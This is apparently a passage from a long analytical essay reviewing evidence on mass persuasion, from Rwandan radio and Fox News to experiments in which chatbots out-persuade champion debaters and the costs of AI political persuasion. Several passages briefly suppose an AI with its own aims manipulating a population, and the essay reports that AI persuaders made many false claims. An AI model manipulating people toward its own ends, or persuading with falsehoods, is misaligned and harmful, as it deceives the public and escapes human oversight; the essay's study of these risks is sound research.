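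He compared reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted there. Of about 509,000 people prosecuted in all, he attributed the participation of roughly 51,000, or 10 per cent, to the station. Good reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference to participation. RTLM accounted for 29 per cent of participation by organised militias, but only 6.5 per cent of participation by other civilians. Most of its effect on the militias spread between neighbouring villages, which suggests that people who heard the broadcasts recruited others who had not.

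The political scientist Scott Straus heard similar accounts when he interviewed more than 200 perpetrators. Local leaders and young toughs formed the core of the violence and went from place to place collecting men. Most interviewees said that radio was not the main reason they had joined in. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus also points out that the station probably could not reach large parts of the country, and that killing began early in some of the most mountainous areas, where reception should have been poor. He calls the station's effect "marginal but real". This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's result than it sounds, since an estimate of 10 per cent leaves 90 per cent to other causes.

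An article in the journal *Civil Wars* raises two further objections, which its author summarises for the American free-speech group FIRE in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. He argues that because Rwandans often listened in groups, reception is a poor measure of how many people heard the broadcasts. He also found that a statistical model could predict which areas were most violent almost as well without the reception data. Neither objection is decisive. If many people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, a comparison based on reception may well understate its effect. And a cause responsible for a tenth of the violence could easily add little to a prediction that depends mostly on the causes of the rest.

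It is less clear what the broadcasts persuaded people of. They spread hatred, but they also told listeners that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. That was true, and a man who already wanted his neighbour's cattle might have acted on it without changing his opinion of him.

### Fox News

Rwanda was at war in 1994 and German democracy was collapsing in 1933, so neither case reveals much about persuasion in a stable country with a free press. Fox News provides better evidence. The conservative American channel began broadcasting in October 1996 and reached different towns in different years, depending on its deals with local cable companies. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that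 had the channel than in towns without it.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting everyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. The figure rises to 11 to 28 per cent if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch are counted. They put the national effect at about 200,000 votes, which was probably enough to decide the 2000 election, since George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

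Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 per cent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox News did have it. Correcting this mistake reduces the estimated effect to about 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu also used a different method, which relies on people watching a channel more when it has a low number. The number depended largely on which slots were free when the local cable company added the channel, and they found no sign that it followed local politics. Two and a half extra minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position.

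They then built a model of viewing and voting and estimated that without the channel, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The estimated effect grew as the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved further right. The later estimates depend more on the model, because by then almost every cable system carried Fox News, leaving few places without it for comparison. If they are even roughly right, one television channel had enough influence to decide the 2004 election, which Bush won by about two and a half points, though Republicans still lost in 2008.

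### Why campaigns usually fail

Election campaigns have had much less effect. In the 1940s, researchers who followed American voters through presidential campaigns found that most became more convinced of their original views and very few changed sides. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reached a similar conclusion with better methods. They combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, that compared voters a campaign contacted with similar voters it did not. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes changed people's minds, but the change had usually faded by the time they voted.

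This result is less at odds with the Fox News studies than it seems. A leaflet in October reaches people who already know which party they prefer and are hearing from both sides. A news channel can reach the same person every evening for years, and it also influences which events seem important. The studies also measure different things. Kalla and Broockman's experiments measure the effect of one more message when rivals are sending messages too, so they cannot show what would happen if one side sent all the messages.

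In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a more general explanation for these failures, arguing that people cannot be as gullible as most accounts of propaganda assume. If speakers could easily exploit listeners, listeners would have done better to stop listening, and human communication would not have lasted. He concludes that people evolved to check what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and accept good arguments. Propaganda and advertising do badly on all these checks, since they come from strangers with an obvious interest in the outcome and cannot answer a listener's objections. Mercier thinks propaganda that seems to work has usually told people what they already believed, or given them an excuse for what they already wanted to do.

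Some of the evidence in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey fits this account well. A newspaper's endorsement affects readers' opinions when the paper usually supports the other party, but not when the endorsement was predictable. The German evidence fits too, because propaganda worked best on people already inclined to agree with it.

Other evidence suggests that people are less careful than Mercier thinks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research on stock analysts who have a reason to recommend certain companies' shares because their employers do business with those companies. Large investors ignored these analysts' recommendations to buy, while small investors followed them. The Fox News effect also did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, even though viewers had plenty of time to notice the channel's bias and allow for it.

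Mercier's argument is strongest against the idea that a clever enough message could make anybody believe anything, and weaker against slow influence on matters people know little about. A voter who has never thought about the electricity grid has few beliefs to check a claim against, and may have no good reason to distrust whoever makes it. The argument also depends partly on the inability of broadcast messages, such as posters, to respond to people's doubts, which a chatbot can do.

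### Control without conviction

A government may be able to keep its citizens quiet without convincing them. China's government pays for a vast number of social media posts by people who pretend to be ordinary users. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, used leaked emails from a propaganda office in one district of Jiangxi province to identify more than 43,000 of these posts, mostly by government employees. Most praised China, its history or its revolutionary heroes. Hardly any argued with anyone, although many observers had assumed that the writers spent their time arguing with the government's critics. The posts came in bursts, often when the authorities had reason to fear protests.

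The researchers reason that arguing keeps people's attention on the grievance, while a flood of cheerful posts moves it elsewhere. They estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. That total is rough, since they extrapolated it from a single district, but the content of the posts is better established. Distraction can succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the government, so it avoids most of the obstacles that Mercier describes.

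Censorship can work without hiding information completely. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing the government's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. Almost half did not use the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Access alone had little effect on what the students knew or believed.

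Chen and Yang then temporarily encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by offering quizzes with small rewards. Many of them kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned a good deal that the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. They passed only a little of this on to their roommates. Censorship can therefore remain effective even when there are quite a few ways around it, as long as most people have no particular reason to use them.

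These results count against the view that people are too stubborn to be managed. The students' opinions changed substantially once they read different news, so restricting their news had kept those opinions in place. Most of them had never felt manipulated, and they had no message to resist.

### Monopoly, audience and force

Control of the media mattered in nearly all of the successful cases. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, in which every major television network supported the government's party except NTV, which broadcast in only some parts of the country. More people voted for the opposition where they could watch NTV, at a persuasion rate of 10.2 per cent, so one dissenting channel partly offset the influence of the others. In the United States, Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and Martin and Yurukoglu calculate that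 cable news could influence elections far more if one owner controlled all of it.

This supports Hanson's view that competition does much to keep organisations under control, though it does not show that AI is inherently safe or dangerous. A country whose people use a dozen rival assistants would resemble one with a dozen news channels. If nearly everyone used the same assistant, its owner would have something closer to the German radio network of 1933, and so would the assistant if it had its own aims.

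The effect of propaganda also depended on its audience. Nazi broadcasts failed in places that did not already lean towards anti-Semitism, and RTLM had less effect in villages where more people had been to primary school. Broadcasting did not create prejudice where it was missing, and an AI might not be able to either. But radio had to send the same message to friendly and hostile towns, while an AI that talked to people individually could leave out whatever would offend each of them.

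The most extreme results also had force behind them. Listeners in Rwanda and Nazi Germany knew that the government would protect people who did what the radio urged, and might punish those who got in the way. In China, the police can step in when distraction fails. A single AI trying to manipulate a society by itself would be at a disadvantage because it has no police, but a government that uses AI already has them.

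It is hard to say how well a monopoly on information would work without force, because the governments in these studies that came closest to a monopoly could also use force. Fox News had neither, and its effect was large for a television channel but far short of control. An AI system that supplied most of a country's information but could not arrest anyone would fall somewhere between these cases, and there are few good historical examples of that.

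The studies also don't test whether more skilled propaganda would have had a greater effect. They measure what happens when more people can hear a message or when a station changes sides, but not what happens when a better propagandist writes the script. They therefore give little support to the premise that institutions do not fail for lack of intelligence. RTLM's presenters and Fox News's producers were human, and a much more capable persuader could have had slightly more influence than they did, or far more.

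## How much an AI can change one person's mind

Experiments with chatbots can test how much a persuader's skill matters, which the studies of radio and television could not. Researchers keep the issue and the time limit of a few minutes the same for thousands of people, and vary who or what argues with them. In the most demanding of these experiments, AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did, but most of the change had disappeared within a year.

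### What the experiments measure

Most of the experiments follow one design. Participants read a political statement, such as a proposal to raise the minimum wage, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to one of two groups. The treatment group exchanges typed messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while the control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

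Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation, and the control group shows how much ratings change without any attempt at persuasion. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group finishes at 62 and the control group at 51, the effect is 11 percentage points.

The 11-point rise is an average, so it does not mean the AI converted 11 per cent of the people it talked to. The average would rise by the same amount if everyone moved 11 points, or if a fifth of people moved 55 points and the rest did not move. Someone who goes from 20 to 31 still disagrees with the statement and will probably still vote against it. Nor is the figure a persuasion rate, which counts people whose behaviour changed. Everyone in the treatment group has the conversation, so the experiments measure persuasion only among people the AI has already reached.

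### Size, training and tailoring

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

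Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much computing in training added only about 1.6 points. Differences in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points and the August 2024 version 8.6, though the researchers believed the two were the same size. They estimated that it would take a hundredfold increase in computing to add about the same 3.2 points.

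The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In the more successful method, a second AI learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one the second AI rated highest. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models whose code anyone can download. It raised one model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate successful conversations brought no significant gain, although *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, lists it among the techniques that mattered most.

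If this holds for newer models, it will be hard to restrict persuasive AI to a few organizations. A small group with a downloaded model and enough recorded conversations could achieve most of the persuasive power of a leading company's model.

Tailoring messages to each listener seems to make AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people expect it to persuade this way. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars think tailoring works, but that the labour of profiling people and writing for each of them has held it back. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models do that work. They told some models what the participant thought about the issue and why, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion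 using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for conversation over a fixed message either, perhaps because a smaller experiment can easily miss a gap of three points.

These results count against the idea that an AI manipulator would succeed by finding each person's weaknesses. They do not refute it, because an assistant could learn much more from months of private conversation than from a few facts on a survey form. Even a chatbot given no personal details tailors its replies to some extent, because it responds to whatever the person types.

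### Facts, true and false

*Levers* compared eight instructions to the models, some based on well-known theories of persuasion. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their own experiences.

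The models that supplied the most information were also less accurate. Across all experiments, an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training, prompt and tailoring moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

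The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". That is only mildly comforting, because a chatbot that runs out of true claims can still persuade people with false ones.

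### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may shift more easily than loyalty to a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could shift support for a candidate. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

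People who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gaps were 10.0 and 9.9 points. These figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so they are larger than a comparison with a neutral control group would show. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. People who initially opposed a chatbot's side moved most. Czarnek told Science in Poland in *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3.

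A smaller experiment in Massachusetts had much larger effects. Voters there were about to decide whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up almost 23 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. This fits Mercier's account, because by late 2024 Americans already had many beliefs about Trump to test claims against, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics.

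Facts mattered here too. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, withholding participants' personal details from the chatbots made no significant difference.

In all three countries, chatbots that supported the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. But the automated checker behind this finding was crude. It gave zero out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's openness and to another praising Trump's integrity, partly because both passages were opinion.

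Science in Poland also reports that the American effects were about four times those of political advertisements in earlier elections. Comparing separate studies is risky because the participants and settings differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) therefore tested AI conversations and campaign advertisements in one experiment. A campaign video raised the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3.

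The video lasted a minute at most, though, while the typical chat had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the AI, so the video may well have been more persuasive per minute. Even that ordinary video had a far larger effect than Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in real elections, which means we can't infer much about votes from any of these numbers alone.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

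In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all told to use information that had worked best in the earlier research. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

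The researchers tried hard to find strong opponents. They began with a sample of the public, then held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back roughly the top tenth. Next, they recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000, on top of a bonus for every conversation. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

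AI beat every group:

| Persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The average effect for AI was about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. The best individual human persuader, a debater after coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, which was below the AI average.

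The coaching was an attempt to let the debaters learn from defeat. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, read the instructions it had followed, and saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person. They could stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written instead. They came back writing slightly longer messages with about half as many claims again, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments instead of its score in the debaters' own.)

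The experiments show that AI is better than experts at persuading strangers by text. Text favors a language model over a canvasser, who normally talks to people in person. Participants were also talking to strangers, whereas people often get their politics from friends and relatives they trust. It is still unknown whether AI would be more persuasive than a good canvasser in person, or than a trusted friend or relative.

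### Fifty words at a time

The most informative result came from a test in which Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI write about as much as the debaters and wait about as long before replying. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and spent about 95 seconds on each. The AI normally wrote 294 words and began almost at once. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would take nearly nine minutes.

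The slower AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. It only tied even though it had more exchanges with each person than the debaters did, 6.4 compared with 4.7, so there is no sign here that it argued better than they did, sentence for sentence.

Having to be brief mostly reduced how much information the AI gave. It made about 12 checkable claims, compared with about 37 in a normal conversation. Participants rated the brief version much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and somewhat lower for how well it understood them. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. With the number of claims taken into account,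 human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were.

This is strong evidence about speed and length, because the researchers controlled both directly. It is weaker evidence about the number of claims, since groups that make more claims may also differ in other ways. The researchers ruled out the explanation that AI is more persuasive because it sounds more certain, since it used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. They could not tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a good case.

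Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide information and found that its effect depended on the model. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13. They tested the instruction and not the number of claims, so their results do not directly contradict the finding about volume. The results do suggest that telling a model to pile up facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

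Participants were also poor at noticing which facts were wrong. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. Someone who hears 37 claims about an unfamiliar policy in 15 minutes cannot check many of them. People may do better at judging the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus views, indicates that a reputation for partisanship would make a chatbot less persuasive.

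### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion matters less if the person then does nothing. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and people who talked to AI gave about 21p more. The gap between the two was 14.7p. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 462* gives a gap of 10.8p, from an earlier version of the paper.

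A pound is not much money, and people may treat a windfall from a survey differently from money already in their bank account. Still, the canvassers worked under the same conditions and raised a third as much.

The AI in this experiment was instead told to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. The reason for the change is in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Points on the agreement scale, by contrast, don't measure a share of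 people.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero, across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A combined strategy that let the model switch between techniques added the most, 23.7 points.

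A likely explanation is that the two effects happen to different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons has little to learn from 20 more facts about them, but may need a push to sign the petition.

The researchers compared versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so this finding does not mean that people who change their minds never act on their new views. With only eight strategies, all of which won fairly similar numbers of signatures, any correlation would also be hard to detect. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that the chatbot with the highest score on an opinion scale would also persuade the most people to protest.

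### What remains after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers again contacted participants in the contest with experts. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions as before, typically ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new £1 gift four and a half months later.

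So about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained. Two points is small, but it is still surprising after a single 14-minute conversation almost a year earlier, and it is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Plausible values range from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers did not publish a plan for this analysis in advance, although they did for the main results, so the figure deserves a little more caution.

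More of the effect remained at shorter follow-ups. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third lasted that long among American voters, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on a tendency for people who moved further at first to be further from their starting point later. When Lin and colleagues simply compared the two groups again, about a quarter of the gap remained, which was too small to rule out chance.

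One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. It could still work quite well in the last week of a campaign, since an effect that lasts a month would outlast the election. Nobody has yet shown whether regular conversations would sustain the effect, as regular viewing may have done for Fox News, or whether people would tire of the arguments.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

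Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in all. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that could easily be due to chance. People can cite this result to argue that AI is no better than humans at persuasion, and at first it seems to contradict the contest with debaters.

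The review mostly covers older AI models, often doing a different task. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and nine of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In seven of the 12, people read a single fixed message. One of the studies, Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had Americans read short messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in late 2022. If AI's advantage comes from producing a lot of relevant information on demand, a short fixed message removes nearly all of that advantage. In that case, the review's average is about what one would expect, given that the debaters tied with the slowed-down AI.

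The studies behind the average also differ widely. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and subject together, conversations were about half a standard deviation more persuasive than fixed messages. They warn that 12 comparisons are too few for such a detailed analysis, so this result is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that the models have improved. They note that earlier research in a similar setting found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human campaign material, whereas the 2025 models were more persuasive than the human material.

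The format probably explains more of the disagreement than the age of the models does, since GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, did well in the *Levers* experiments.

### An ordinary method at an unusual speed

Giving people reasons and evidence is one of the most ordinary ways to persuade them. The experiments found no secret technique, and the strategies that sound most manipulative, such as exploiting personal details, added little. In every case, a researcher also chose which side the AI argued for. All of this fits the amplification claim. An AI that chose its own side could use the same method, but these experiments cannot show whether one would.

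Where the claims were true, much of the persuasion was not manipulation. Persuasion is closer to manipulation when a third of the claims are false, or when they come too fast for anyone to evaluate.

Yet no human can do this unaided. The debaters knew what the AI was doing, had seen it done and had money at stake, but they still could not type fast enough. An organisation could probably close the gap in a single conversation by giving its campaigner a researcher and a file of prepared answers, which the experiments did not allow, but it could not do so in a million conversations at once. The health ministry that cannot afford to send a nurse to every hesitant parent is short of well-informed people's time, which is what the AI supplied.

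These results bear on the argument that institutions fail to control people for reasons that AI would not change. Champion debaters moved the audience by 8 points and an AI moved the same audience by 13, so the debaters had not reached the limit of what people will accept. But the AI gained the extra points by saying more. These experiments don't show that a cleverer argument of the same length would have done better, and the modest gains from larger models suggest that cleverness alone adds little.

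Adding more claims brings diminishing returns. Persuasiveness rose by the same amount each time the number of claims was multiplied by the same factor, and tripling them from 12 to 37 went with a gain of about four points. If that pattern continued, another four points would take more than 100 claims. At the AI's usual number of words per claim, that is over 5,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading on a subject the reader did not choose.

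## From persuading individuals to moving a population

The people in the chatbot experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and they read what the AI wrote because that was the task. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to find people, interest them and keep them talking long enough to make a case. Any effect must then last through the following months, when the same people will hear opposing arguments.

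### A rough calculation

Each of these steps reduces the effect, and the reductions multiply. Leaving rivals aside for the moment, the average change in opinion across a population is roughly:

average shift = reach × immediate effect × share retained

The effect on a whole population depends on reach, the share of people who have the conversation. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, AI moved people by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained about ten months later. If the same AI talked to 1 per cent of a country, the national average would shift by about 0.02 points over the same period, or by about 0.95 points if it talked to half the country.

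The earlier British experiments, in which about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month, supply the third column here:

| Share of population reached | Shift straight afterwards (points) | After a month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 per cent | 1.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent | 6.45 | 2.58 | 0.95 |

These figures measure attitudes on policy questions, not votes. Chatbots shifted American voters' preference between Trump and Harris by only about 1.5 points. If a chatbot had talked to half the electorate the day before the vote, the average preference would have shifted by about 0.75 points. That might have decided an election as close as the one in 2000, but not most elections.

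The formula assumes that everyone responds as the participants did, which probably makes the results too high. It also assumes that each person has only one conversation and never repeats any of it to a friend, which could make the results too low. The size of the second error is hard to guess, because the students in Beijing told their roommates little of what they had read, while in Rwanda much of the radio's effect on the militias seems to have spread from village to village.

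### Getting someone to answer

Reach is the number in the formula that varies most, and the 2026 American midterm elections gave some idea of how low it can be. Several campaigns had chatbots text voters, answer their questions and sometimes try to change their minds. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. One firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to a little over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent.

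*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, about 17,000 of a million targeted voters would reply, and perhaps 2,500 would stay for at least an hour. Even if the opinions of all 17,000 shifted as much as those of the people in the experiments, the average opinion of the million would shift by 0.22 points at first and by 0.03 after ten months.

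Many of the people who reply to a party's text probably support the party already, which leaves less room to persuade them. Texting could therefore be more useful for getting people to act than for changing their minds, since in the petition experiments most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people who work in political texting expect AI to revolutionise it, while others think campaign texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

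### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can pay to reach more people, so cost matters as much as the response rate. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for conventional advertising.

In the first experiment, on 5,198 Americans in December 2024, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of the increase remained in both groups. A second experiment compared the chatbot with ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and again the chatbot had no clear advantage. The difference in cost therefore comes from the cost of reaching people and from how well each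 method works outside an experiment.

The advertising estimate uses a price of $50 per 1,000 showings on YouTube. It assumes that an advertisement has 1 per cent as much effect on someone waiting for another video as on someone paid to watch the advertisement. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 showings, which cost $100.

For the chatbot, they bought real ads on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including about five cents to run the AI, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of conversations persuade someone lastingly, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced that cost to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site reduced it to $48.

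The comparison depends heavily on an assumption that favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cut the effect of the advertisements to 1 per cent but did not reduce the effect of the conversations. The 1 per cent was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If real conversations worked half as well as those in the experiment, the chatbot would cost $96 to $148 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect of advertising and overestimated that of the chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence that AI is the cheaper method. The calculation also counts people as "persuaded voters" if they support a policy five weeks later, even if they vote as before.

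Running the AI accounted for about 1 per cent of the cost of a conversation, and nearly all the rest went on getting somebody to start one, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce the total. More persuasive AI would do more to reduce the cost per persuaded voter. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, newer models raised support for the same policy by 20.3 points. If the same share of that effect lasted as in the earlier experiment, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third.

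The number of people willing to talk to a chatbot also limits what money can achieve. Of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 voters, while a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Both methods would therefore persuade about one voter for every 2,000 people who see the invitation or the advertising. The chatbot persuades a much larger share of the people it talks to, but too few people talk to it for that to give it an advantage overall.

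### When both sides have the same AI

Suppose two parties disagree about a tax, and each has the same AI talk to the same half of the country. If each moves those people 12.9 points in its own direction, the effects cancel and average opinion doesn't change. If one party reaches 50 per cent of the country and the other 40 per cent, only the difference in reach affects the average, and ten months later the shift is 0.19 points, even though both parties may have spent a fortune.

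There is some evidence for the symmetry this example depends on. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a liberal or a conservative position moved people towards that position. The effects differed in size, so they would probably cancel only roughly. It is also a guess that opposing effects simply subtract, because someone who hears two fluent cases might settle on the first or lose patience with both.

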